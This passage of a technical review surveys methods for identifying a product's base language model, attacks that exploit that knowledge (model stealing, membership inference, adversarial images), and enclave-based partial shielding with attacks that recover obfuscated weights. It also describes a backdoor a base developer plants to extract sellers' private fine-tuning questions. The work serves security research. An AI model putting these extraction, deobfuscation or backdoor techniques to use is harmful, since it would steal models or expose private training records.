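Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts on which the base slightly prefers one of two chosen words, then check whether the product has the same preferences. Their method, LLMPrint, can use token probabilities if an API provides them, and otherwise estimates the preferences by repeating each prompt. They report high detection rates and almost no false alarms on five bases and about 700 derivatives. Zhang and colleagues' comparison gave LLMPrint a score of only 51.6%, but they had cut the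 search to a third of the word pairs and a fifth of the steps to save computing time. Neither result shows how well the full version would do on products with chat formatting.

### Naming several possible sources

A product can derive from more than one earlier model. Thomson Reuters' larger model, for example, derives from Snowdon, which derives from Qwen. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a method that returns a list of likely sources instead of a single name.

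They begin with a pool of candidates and measure how far each one's answers are from the product's, using up to 100,000 prompts. Then they test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain by shuffling the distances among the candidates 1,000 times. If it is, they move it to the list and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when none of the remaining candidates is unusually close.

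Qiu and colleagues tested this method on 455 models, most with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates included a product's parent and grandparent, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 names. This makes the method a good first step for an auditor, who can then examine two or three models closely instead of 50.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the list will include every true source at least 95% of the time. But the proof defines the "true sources" as the candidates whose answers are closest to the product's, so the guarantee is weaker than the word "provable" in the title suggests. If an unrelated twin were closer than the real parent, as in the Pythia example, the twin would count as the source. A grandparent that was further away than the parent would not count, and Qiu and colleagues found that similarity falls with each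 generation. The 96% measured on real models is better evidence than the proof.

They also suggest using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", since it averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and was close to zero when it did. But a high p-value only means that no candidate stood out, so a seller could get a high score because its real base was missing from the pool.

### What each test requires

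| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Text from the product, the candidates and good controls | Over 600, 30 million to 4 billion parameters | Linking models with similar training data; missing derivatives behind chat formatting |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The base's training data in order; token probabilities or a very large number of text replies | Over 40 fine-tunes, 1 to 12 billion parameters | Missing some small, badly degraded models |
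| Shared wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the base; 160 text replies from the product | 56, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Confusing members of the same family |
| Word preferences (Hu and colleagues) | The base's weights; text or token probabilities from the product | Five bases and about 700 derivatives | Missing derivatives whose quality has fallen |
| List of sources (Qiu and colleagues) | A pool that includes the true base; tens of thousands of text replies | 455, mostly 135 million to 3 billion parameters | Extra names; false reassurance if the base is missing |

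All the models in the table are small by current commercial standards. Qwen3.5-397B, the base of the larger Thomson model, has about 28 times as many parameters as the largest model Zhang and colleagues tested. Size may help the training-order test, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found that larger Pythia models kept a clearer trace of the order. It could help or hurt the other tests. Better models make fewer mistakes, which may leave less to compare, but the remaining mistakes could be more distinctive.

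### Heavy retraining

A seller that trains a base model for long enough will have a different model. Nikolić and colleagues argue that few sellers will go that far, because it would cost nearly as much as pretraining from scratch. But their results show that milder changes can defeat first-token agreement. In 7% of cases in one collection and 11% in the other, some other model agreed with the product more often than the product's true base did, and using more prompts would not have fixed those cases.

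The effect of training order lasts much longer. Kuditipudi and colleagues treated a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters as the base after 70,000 training steps and as the product after 140,000. Although the product had twice as much training as the base, the p-value was still about 10⁻⁶⁶. An Olmo model gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens, though the test needed 64 million tokens of queries. A later version, trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens of queries.

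Amounts like these are far beyond ordinary fine-tuning, so a seller with a budget similar to that of Thomson's final training run probably couldn't erase the order of a large base by training alone. But the Pythia and Olmo runs continued on the same general kind of data, and a long run on very different data might disrupt the order more.

Some of the derivatives that went undetected were poor models. The training-order test gave p-values above 10⁻⁵ for three Pythia fine-tunes, all of which had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with errors of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their bases. Hu and colleagues also found that the derivatives LLMPrint missed tended to have lost a lot of general ability. A seller could hide its base model this way, but its product would be worse.

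Repeated fine-tuning by different companies may be a more realistic problem. Qiu and colleagues found that a model's first-token agreement was noticeably lower with its grandparent than with its parent, while the meaning of the answers was more stable. A product two steps removed from its base, like Thomson, may therefore be easier to trace by comparing meanings than exact words.

### Similar training data and missing candidates

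Unrelated models can behave alike because developers often train on the same public text, and some train on answers from the same popular chatbots. Control models account for this only if they were trained on the same kinds of data. For example, if a tester suspects that a medical chatbot was built on a particular medical base model but uses only general-purpose controls, the tester could mistake ordinary medical knowledge for evidence of descent.

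Stemma reduces the problem of shared data by focusing on wrong answers that an unrelated model seldom gives, but doesn't eliminate it, because two developers' models can learn the same error from the same source. The training-order test is the only one of the five whose design rules out shared data as an explanation.

A different kind of error occurs when the true base model is missing from the tester's list of candidates. Suppose a seller used a new version of Qwen and the tester has only the previous one. The old version may well be closer to the product than anything else on the list, so the tester names it. That answer is good enough for a customer who only wants to know which company's models the product depends on. But if the new version had different licence terms, it would be unfair to accuse the seller of breaking the old version's licence.

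Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by testing one training run at a time against chance, without ranking it against other candidates. If the true base is an unrelated model, the result should be negative, but the tester still doesn't learn what the base is.

### Sellers who try to hide the base

Both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the seller is not trying to defeat the test, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a seller who is trying to. Such a seller might alter the product's answers, or detect and block queries that look like a test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that drawing all their questions from one public exam makes this easier, and suggest using a private or more varied set of questions.

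Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test to remain valid even if everyone knows how it works. Publishing the method therefore doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm against an innocent seller, though a determined seller may still escape detection. A company can also interfere without targeting the test, by withholding token probabilities and limiting queries for ordinary commercial reasons. The test with the strongest statistical evidence is the easiest to obstruct because it needs millions of replies, which those limits could prevent a tester from collecting. They would hardly affect a tester who needs 160.

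Base models are also harder to identify when a product combines several models. If a seller sends legal questions to one model and everything else to another, a tester may measure a mixture of the two models' outputs, or identify a model that handles only part of the work.

A base developer could run Stemma first, which would flag about 187 products in the example of 10,000. The developer could then run the training-order test on only those products or ask their sellers for records. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on a Stemma score alone, and recommend checking it against documentation, licences and other technical evidence.

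## What an attacker gains by knowing the base model

An attacker who has identified a seller's base model can download it and use it to copy the product, cause the product to make errors, or find out whose records the seller trained it on. To show that knowing the base helps, researchers have to compare an attacker who has the right base with one who has a wrong base or none. They have done this for copying and for identifying training records, but hardly at all for causing errors.

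### Copying a classifier

Model stealing means training a copy of a model on its answers to queries. Chen and colleagues tested whether starting the copy from the base model of the commercial product helps.

The four targets, each built on a different base model, sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as ships and frogs, and returned only a label. The attacker had none of the seller's photographs, so it sent pictures from CIFAR-100, a public collection of similar images in 100 other categories. The target has no label for an apple, for example, so it has to choose one of its ten, and the copy can still learn from that answer.

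For each target, the researchers trained 12 copies that started from pretrained models (four bases, each with three designs for the new final layers) and one that started from random weights. They measured how often each copy was right and how often it agreed with the target, mistakes included. After about 10,000 queries, copies that started from the same base as the target did best on both measures. They did fairly well even when their final layers had a different design from the target's.

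However, the attacker's pictures closely resembled the seller's data, which made copying easier. Someone trying to copy a classifier of rare skin diseases might struggle to find 10,000 suitable pictures, even with the right base model.

### Copying an adapter

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *StolenLoRA* by generating the pictures. Their attacker knows the names of the product's categories. A language model writes a range of descriptions for each name, and an image generator turns those into pictures. The attacker then trains its own adapter on the product's answers to these pictures.

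The researchers attacked five image classifiers, each a rank-4 adapter on the same public base, with 10,000 queries each. They define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the product's. If the product is right 90% of the time and the copy 81%, the attack scores 90%. The table gives the results for their more advanced method:

| Task | Product's accuracy | Success rate, same base | Success rate, different base |
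|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.09% | 83.13% | 56.92% |
| Everyday objects | 94.47% | 94.53% | 68.82% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 96.60% | 76.09% |
| Food | 91.07% | 88.47% | 48.90% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 88.65% | 61.99% |

The attack's success rate was 21 to 40 percentage points higher with the right base. The 96.60% figure in the paper's abstract comes from the same-base test on indoor scenes, although the abstract reads as if the attack reached that rate even with a different base.

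The comparison probably overstates the value of having the right base. The other base had the same architecture but was pretrained by a different method and on a smaller dataset, so it may simply have been a worse starting point. A real attacker who didn't know the base would probably pick the strongest public model, which could well be the one the seller had picked.

The right base mattered even more for KnockoffNets, an older, cruder attack that sends existing photographs. Its success rate on birds was 80.54% with the same base and 7.69% with the different one. A better method can therefore partly make up for a wrong base.

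A copy built on the wrong base model may be good enough for some purposes. When Wang, Teng and colleagues trained such a copy on the seller's actual training data, it matched the product more closely on ordinary pictures for the task than on unrelated ones. A rival that wants to sell a bird-recognition service needs the copy to match the product only on ordinary bird pictures, but someone who wants to test an attack on the copy before trying it on the product needs the two to behave alike on strange inputs too.

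Sellers have some defences that don't depend on hiding the base, though none is very strong. Returning only labels lowered the copy's accuracy on birds from 75.35% to 67.00% in a simpler version of the attack. The researchers also trained two adapters to be accurate but to give scores as different as possible, and answered each query with one of them at random. This cut the accuracy of the KnockoffNets copy from 70.90% to 20.78%, but the copy made with their own advanced method lost only about 10%.

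All these tests used image classifiers. There is less evidence about language-model adapters, though *VeilTune* (2026) describes how a customer can copy one while taking part in joint fine-tuning.

### Causing errors on purpose

In 2018, Wang and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of one person so that the base model produced nearly the same features for it as for a photograph of someone else. A product with a frozen base model would then probably identify the altered photograph as the second person. Each image took about two minutes to prepare, and the attacker had to send the product only the finished image.

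The researchers tried this on four products, with 1,000 pairs of pictures each:

| Product | Layers the seller froze | Product gave the label the attacker chose | Product gave any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Iris recognition | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked best where the seller had changed the base least. But some of the errors had little to do with the base, because the iris recogniser was so sensitive to small disturbances that almost any alteration made it fail.

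The attacker had the right base in every test, so the tests didn't measure how much worse it would have done with a wrong one. But the right base was not enough by itself. When the researchers used a standard attack that fools the base's own classification layer, fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures also fooled the products. The attacker also had to match features at the right layer. On the face recogniser, success fell to 1.2% when it used layer 10 instead of layer 15.

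These results are now mostly of historical interest because many sellers use adapters that alter layers throughout the model, or retrain all of it. An adapted model may stay close to its base, as Zhao and colleagues found for language models, but the 2018 tests included no adapters.

*One Leak Away* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned by sellers from a public base can inherit its weaknesses. In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that access to a model's weights probably makes attacks more successful or cheaper. They add that attacks often succeed without the weights, and that much of what researchers know about the flaws of closed models began with work on open ones. If an attack developed on one model also works on unrelated models, the attacker may not need to know the product's base.

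Zingg and colleagues also think openness currently favours attackers because language models are hard to repair. Simple fixes tend to be fragile, and a thorough one may require retraining. Even when the base developer publishes a repaired version, the seller's product keeps the flaw until the seller fine-tunes that version. But unlike the base developer, a seller that offers only an API can filter answers, watch for abuse and block accounts. These measures work whether or not attackers know the base model.

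### Finding private records

A hospital might fine-tune a public model on patients' notes and sell access to the result. An attacker who already has a note, or can guess its wording, could use membership inference to check whether the hospital trained on it. If the model serves only patients with a certain disease, finding that the note was in the training data could reveal the patient's diagnosis.

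A model usually predicts text better if it trained on that text. As in the training-order test, a reference model corrects for text that is easy for any model:

score = (product's prediction error on the text) ÷ (reference model's error on the same text)

An attacker who knows the base model can score a text by dividing the product's error on it by the base's error. A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that the product's error is 1.15 on a routine note and 2.1 on an unusual one. From these errors alone, the routine note seems more likely to have been in the training data. If the base's errors on the same notes are 1.2 and 3.0, the scores are 0.96 and 0.70, and the unusual note now seems more likely. The base is a natural reference because it is the same model before it was trained on any private records.

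In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks that try to tell whether a record was in the training data of a language model with an adapter. They measured the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The best attacks on Llama-2 scored between 0.721 and 0.775, depending on the dataset. Comparing the adapted model with its base consistently made attacks stronger, and no other reference model worked as well.

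In those tests, the seller had published the adapter, which can't run without its base, so the seller would normally have named the base anyway. The attacker also needed information from inside the model, and Ran and colleagues note that commercial APIs such as OpenAI's don't supply it. A seller that returns only text would be much harder to attack this way.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B in four ways on each of six datasets. Four datasets, including books, computer code and company emails, resembled the model's pretraining data. The other two, German Wikipedia articles and dialogues with summaries, did not.

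The weakest attacker had no reference model and the next had the base. The strongest had a *shadow model*, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the same base in the same way on other records from the same private dataset. These are the average scores on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, without any privacy protection:

| What the attacker had | Data similar to pretraining data | Different data |
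|---|---|---|
| No reference model | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The base | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| A shadow model | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Access to the base model raised the score by 0.26 on similar data and 0.11 on different data. Prediction errors suggest why the gain was smaller on different data. Fine-tuning on company emails barely changed the average error on unseen emails (2.39 before and 2.40 after), so when the product did much better than the base on a particular email, the product had probably trained on that email. Fine-tuning on dialogues lowered the average error on unseen dialogues from 2.75 to 2.31. The product then beat the base on nearly every dialogue, including those it had never seen, so the comparison revealed less about whether it had trained on a particular one.

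The result also depended on how the seller fine-tuned the model. When the seller trained an adapter on the dialogues, an attacker who had the base model scored 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. When the seller fully fine-tuned the model on the same data, the attacker scored 0.94.

A shadow model gives the best results, but building one requires both the base model and a sample of the private dataset. Few outsiders have both, though a former employee or a partner hospital might.

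### What differential privacy adds

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. During training, the seller caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

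Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. A smaller ε means more privacy.

At ε = 0.1, including a record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record is in the data can become at most about 52.5% sure. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, and the same attacker could in principle become 99.97% sure. The guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore very weak, and any real protection depends on the attacker failing to learn as much as it allows.

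Marek and colleagues found that most attackers failed. At ε = 8, an attacker who knew the base model scored 0.55 on similar data and 0.51 on different data, compared with 0.97 and 0.88 without protection. In these tests, a modest amount of noise removed nearly all the benefit of that knowledge. An attacker with a shadow model still scored 0.78 and 0.73. The researchers therefore consider ε = 8 too weak for sensitive data and recommend values below 0.1.

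At ε = 0.1, the shadow-model scores averaged 0.64 and 0.61, but the definition implies a maximum of about 0.525 for an attacker who has no other information about which records the seller used. The extra accuracy probably came from the shadow model. If its training data included some of the records that served as outsiders in the test, it could have helped the attacker rule those out without any information from the product. The same effect may have raised the scores at ε = 8.

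The guarantee also covers less than a hospital might assume, because the researchers cut all the text into 256-token pieces and counted each piece as one record. A patient whose notes filled 20 pieces would have much weaker protection than ε implies.

Noise also makes the product worse. At ε = 8, the model kept about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning on dialogues but none of the gain from German Wikipedia, where its average error was 2.73 both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers chose their settings to make the four fine-tuning methods comparable, so a seller that tuned for quality might do better. A seller that can't accept the loss could try *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the model during training. Ran and colleagues found that it reduced the leak from adapters without making them much less useful.

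### When the base itself is the attack

The attacker may also be the developer who published the base model. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer can plant a backdoor in a model before releasing it. After a seller fine-tunes that model on private data, the developer can recover questions from the seller's training set through ordinary access to the product. In the paper's realistic tests, the developer recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions.

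A developer who tampers with a base model can also plant a watermark in it and use that to find the model inside a seller's product, so keeping the base secret would not protect the seller. Secrecy would only make a recall harder if someone discovered the tampering.

The attack relies on the model having been trained to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which is a common default. A seller that trains only on the answers should be less exposed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried several other defences, including differential privacy, and found none that worked well without making the product noticeably worse.

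### What secrecy is worth

Most of these experiments measure the benefit of *having* the right base model. Anyone can download a public base model, so an attacker may have the right one without knowing it is right. An experiment to measure the benefit of knowing should compare an attacker who knows which base was used with one who has to try every plausible candidate.

If there are n plausible bases, an attacker who doesn't know the base does at most about n times as much work as one who does know it. If the bases are equally likely and the attacker tries them one at a time, the average is about (n + 1) ÷ 2 times as much work. For the seven candidates in the main experiment of Chen and colleagues, keeping the base secret multiplies the work by about seven at most and about four on average.

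An attacker can usually do better than that. These are the costs of copying a classifier with 10,000 queries:

| What the attacker does | Queries to the product | Copies to train |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows the base | 10,000 | 1 |
| Identifies the base first | 10,700 | 1 |
| Trains a copy from every base on the same answers | 10,000 | 7 |
| Starts again for every base | 70,000 | 7 |

Identifying the base model first adds 7% to the number of queries. Reusing the same answers for all seven copies adds no queries, so the seller sees the same traffic as from an attacker who already knew the base model. To choose among the copies, the attacker can set aside a few hundred of the answers and keep the copy that agrees with them best.

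The simpler version of StolenLoRA would allow this, because it chooses its pictures without reference to the copy. It had success rates of 86% to 96% with the right base. The more advanced version picks the pictures on which the copy is least certain, so different bases would lead to different queries, but the attacker could still identify the base first. The gap of 21 to 40 points therefore comes mainly from building on a model that the attacker can also download, and very little of it depends on whether the seller names that model.

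The same estimate applies to an attacker who has found a flaw in one base model and wants to exploit it widely. If 1,000 products are spread evenly over seven base models, an attacker with a public list would try only the 143 affected products. Without the list, the attacker would have to try all 1,000, again seven times the work.

Wang and colleagues argue that only a few of the many public models are good enough for any common task, so seven is a reasonable number of candidates. The more candidates there are, the more an attacker gains by identifying the base before doing anything expensive. A rival that repeated Thomson's final training run from each of seven bases could spend about $3.2 million, so it would almost certainly test for the base first.

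### When secrecy is worth more

The estimate assumes that the right base is on the attacker's list. A seller might start from a version of Qwen that a partner had adapted and never published. The attacker could then try every public model and still have only a model related to the true base. That may be enough for copying, but it may be less useful for attacks that depend on matching the base's features closely. In this case the partner's unpublished weights protect the seller, and most of that protection would remain even if everyone knew the model came from Qwen.

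The attacker also has to tell when it has found the right base. This is easy with copying, because the best copy is the one that agrees with the product most often. In membership inference, seven reference models may disagree about whether a patient's note was in the training data, and the product's outputs don't show which is correct. The attacker would have to identify the base another way before it could trust any of them.

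Combining base models can make them harder to identify. If a product uses an image model and a language model, each from a list of seven, there are 49 possible pairs. An attacker who can test the two models separately has only 14 candidates to check, but one who sees only their combined output may have to consider all 49. The attacker also has to start again each time the seller changes its base.

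Secrecy is worth most when the attacker gets only a few tries. Suppose that a door with face recognition locks after three failures, and that an altered photograph works 92.6% of the time if the attacker made it with the right base and never otherwise. An attacker who knows the base will almost certainly get in. One who has to choose among seven equally likely bases can try three of them, and gets in with a probability of

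3/7 × 0.926 ≈ 40%

That is a real improvement, but 40% is still far too high for a lock. The base model also wouldn't stay secret if the same company offered its face recogniser through an API, because an attacker could identify the base by sending 700 test images before trying the lock.

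## Does withholding part of a model protect it

An attacker who has found the right base model still lacks the seller's changes to it. If the product runs on the seller's servers, the attacker can learn about those changes only from the product's answers. But if the seller installs the product on a phone or a customer's computers, whoever controls the machine can read the weights from its memory. Running the whole product in a secure enclave would prevent this, but on ordinary hardware it can make the model up to 50 times slower. Designers have therefore looked for a small part they can hide while leaving the rest exposed.

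### Five ways to split a finished model

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding part of a model protects it from an attacker who has the public base model. They sorted ten designs published between 2018 and 2023 into five groups, rebuilt one from each group, and used those five to protect image classifiers that returned only labels.

The attacker works out the product's architecture and downloads a public model with the same architecture or an equivalent one. The attacker then builds a copy from the product's exposed weights, using the public model's weights in place of those the enclave hides. For example, if the enclave holds the first four layers, the copy combines the public model's first four layers with the product's remaining layers. Finally, the attacker trains the copy on the product's answers to a few images, fewer than 1% of the number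 the seller trained on.

The example in this table is a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into ten categories. The averages cover 12 combinations of network and dataset:

| What the enclave holds | Copy's accuracy in the example | Average accuracy relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19.88% | 1.00 |
| 20% of the layers, chosen at random (SOTER) | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| The largest 1% of the weights (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 3.91 |
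| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| Simple operations between layers, with the exposed weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 |

In their introduction, Zhang, Gong and colleagues summarise this as 3.76 to 3.92 times the accuracy of copies made against a fully shielded model, compared with 4.24 times for an unprotected model. Their detailed results are slightly worse for the defences, since two of the five designs had ratios above 4. Against ShadowNet, the attacker used the public model to undo the disguise and recovered 95% of the disguised weights.

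The ratios are so large partly because the attacker had few queries. With many more, it could make a better copy of even a fully shielded model. An enclave can at most force the attacker to fall back on learning from the product's answers, and these designs barely did that.

These defenses did somewhat better at protecting the training data. Membership inference was right 50% of the time against a fully shielded model, which is no better than guessing, and nearly 70% of the time against an unprotected one. SOTER reduced its accuracy to 58% on average, but ShadowNet made no difference.

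Hiding more of the model helps, but a seller can't easily tell how much is enough. The four designs with an adjustable hidden share had to run between 82% and 95% of the computation in the enclave, on average, to match full shielding against copying. The amount also varied unpredictably. When the enclave held the last layers of AlexNet, an older network, 39% of the computation was enough for two datasets, while the other two needed all of it.

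### Training first and splitting later

Zhang, Gong and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of the steps. In all five designs, the seller fine-tunes the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. By then the data has affected weights throughout the model, so every exposed layer reveals some of its effects. If the finished model is Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the public base plus the changes from fine-tuning, the attacker has all of Φ₀ and every part of ΔΦ outside the enclave. The missing parts of ΔΦ are often small enough that the attacker can make up for them with a little training.

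Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the private part of the model from the public part before training. The seller leaves the public base unchanged and attaches small trainable pieces called slices, each of which takes the output of one layer and feeds its result into another layer nearby. The seller trains only the slices on the private data. The seller starts with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original product's.

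When the product runs, the enclave computes the slices and some simple operations, while an ordinary graphics chip does the base model's heavy multiplications. The enclave also has to disguise the data it sends to the chip, since someone who saw enough of what went into and came out of a slice could probably copy it. It adds a random mask r to the data h. The chip's operation g is linear, so the enclave can remove the mask's effect afterwards:

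g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

For example, if g multiplies by 3, h is 5 and r is 100, the chip receives 105 and returns 315. The enclave subtracts g(r), which is 300, and gets 15. The seller must calculate g(r) in advance, or the enclave must do so when it is idle.

Copies made against TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made against a fully shielded model, and membership inference did no better than guessing. In the ResNet18 example, the copy was right 31.40% of the time, which is higher than 19.88% but still too inaccurate for the copy to be useful as a product. When the researchers varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

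The enclave did about 5% of the computation on average. The product's accuracy fell by a relative 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which mostly gained accuracy because TEESlice replaced it with a better network. Speed fell by more. On a desktop computer, ResNet18 processed about 8 images a second inside the enclave, 47 to 65 with TEESlice, and 289 with no protection. TEESlice was therefore fast enough for live video, but four to six times slower than no protection.

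### Extending TEESlice to language models

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the design to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The slices are LoRA adapters, and the seller removes those with the smallest weights first. This suits sellers because many already train adapters on a frozen base.

But masking doesn't work for *attention*, the step in which a transformer compares the words of a text with each other. Attention multiplies two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the user's input. If the enclave adds a mask to each, the chip returns

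(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The enclave can calculate only rs in advance. Calculating qs or rk takes as much work as calculating qk directly, so sending the task to the chip saves the enclave no work. Li and colleagues therefore use training to replace some of the model's attention steps with a simpler kind that multiplies the input only by fixed weights.

Li and colleagues describe their main test as one on large language models, but it used vision transformers, which classify images. The slices accounted for about 0.09% of the computation, and accuracy fell by a relative 0.235%. The 0.09% excludes the enclave's other operations and the time spent moving data to and from the chip. In the earlier image classifiers, these operations and transfers took more than half of the running time. Li and colleagues did not measure the transformers' speed, so it is unclear how much protection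 would slow them down.

They also tested BART, an older language model, on three text classification tasks. The attacker's copy was right 55.5% of the time against TEESlice, 56.1% against full shielding, and 81.5% with no protection. These results are encouraging, but choosing between a few labels is much simpler than writing a legal memo, and none of the tests involved a chatbot.

### Disguising the exposed weights

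TEESlice only works if the seller trains the product in a particular way. Other designers have continued to start from a finished model and disguise the weights they leave exposed, so that only the enclave can make sense of the chip's results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that a single formula with four operations covers seven such designs:

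disguised weights = (W + S + L)DΠ

Here S changes a small fraction of the entries in the weight matrix W, L adds a low-rank matrix like the one in an adapter, D rescales each column, and Π shuffles the columns. Six of the seven designs use only one of these operations. The enclave can undo all four with little computation.

The scheme is weak because each column still points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the public base. If D doubles the column (3, 4), the result (6, 8) is longer but has the same direction. An attacker who finds (3.1, 3.9) in the public base can infer that the two columns probably correspond. Accidental matches are unlikely because real columns have hundreds of entries or more.

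Zhou and colleagues used this principle to build an attack. Some designs change the disguise regularly for extra security, but this gives the attacker several versions of the same weights, which can be compared to remove L. The attacker then matches the columns with those of the base to undo the shuffling, and fine-tunes the result on a small number of the product's answers. The copies were right about 90% of the time on average when tested against five published disguises and a combination of all four operations. An attacker with the undisguised weights scored 91.1%, and one with only the base and the same amount of data scored 62.5%.

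*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack, which uses only the public base and the disguised weights and needs no answers from the product. It reconstructs weights disguised by ArrowCloak, the most elaborate of the seven designs. In one test, the reconstructed model matched the original on 98.35% of outputs.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows together as well as columns. On average, it brought the copies back down to the level of an attacker without the weights. But they tested it only against the attack they had designed for the older disguises, and they do not claim it would withstand an attack designed for the new one. The older disguises had also withstood the attacks that their own designers tried.

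Both attacks need the right base model, but keeping its name secret is unlikely to protect a seller much. An attacker with the disguised weights could compare their columns with those of every plausible public model, and the true base should match far better than the others.

Some disguises fail even if the attacker has no public base model for comparison. The enclave needs the effect of every mask it uses, and calculating this for a fresh mask takes as much work as the original multiplication, so some designs store a small set of masks and mix them in random proportions. The mixtures look random, but they all lie in a small space that an attacker can identify after observing enough of them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* used this to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and found that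 the attack also works on models with 405 billion parameters. TEESlice would need fresh masks to avoid a similar problem, which would require more storage or more calculation in advance.

### Hiding the first layers of a closed model

Huang, Li and colleagues developed their proposal for banks and hospitals into a system called SOLID in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024, revised 2025). SOLID hides a few of a closed model's first layers in an enclave and leaves the others open for fine-tuning.

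If the vendor hides the last layer instead, the exposed layers before it still produce the right internal representation of the text, and the attacker only has to train the copy to turn this into an answer. An error in the first layers affects every layer after them. On Llama2-7B, hiding any one layer before about the fourteenth limited the copy to roughly 20% of the original's score, while hiding a later one protected the model less. On the smaller Phi-2, only hiding the very first layers gave good protection.

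Hiding more layers leaves fewer for the customer to adapt. Hiding five layers of Llama2-7B instead of one reduced its accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics from 29% to 21%. SOLID therefore searches for the smallest number of layers that must be hidden to keep the model safe.

Testing every option with a real attack would take a lot of training, so SOLID estimates the result. It replaces the first layer with random weights and measures the model's error on 1,500 sample texts, then does the same for the first two layers, and so on. It stops at the smallest number l for which

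error with the first l layers random ≥ 0.95 × error with every layer random

SOLID relies on the idea that an attacker's training will move the weights only a little from where they start, so a copy that starts badly will probably end badly. The correlation between its estimate and the copy's actual score was between −0.92 and −0.98 for four models, but only about −0.33 for OPT-350M. Hiding the middle layers worked best in that small model, so SOLID would have chosen the wrong layers.

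The researchers tested five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attacker trained on 51,000 questions and instructions, and its copy then took 16 standard tests. These are the copy's average scores as a percentage of the original's, for four of the models:

| Model | Share of parameters SOLID hides | SOLID | Everything hidden | Only the last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.5% | 21.9% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
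| Llama2-7B | 3.16% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.16% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 6.25% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the copies' 22% score came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points, so it is an inflated measure of their ability. They scored almost nothing on mathematics, programming and open questions. Against SOLID, using 500,000 examples instead of 51,000 raised the score of the Llama2-7B copy only from 25.3% to 25.8%. When only the last layer was hidden, the same increase raised it from 86.5% to 96.9%. Customers lost little, since fine-tuning the exposed layers worked almost as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

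But the attacker in these tests filled the hidden layers with random weights, which was an important weakness. When every layer was hidden, it had to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 51,000 examples, which was bound to fail. A real attacker would start from the best public model it could find. The tests therefore show that SOLID's exposed layers are of little use to an attacker with no trained layers to put in front of them, but they don't show how well SOLID would resist a competent attempt to copy the model's answers.

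If the seller has fine-tuned a public base, the attacker can use the base's first layers in place of the hidden ones. Serdab also hid the first layers, and the copy made this way in the ResNet18 example was right 93.94% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about SOLID, because Serdab protected image classifiers and SOLID protects language models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SOLID also doesn't protect training data from membership inference.

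### Testing a model with locked abilities

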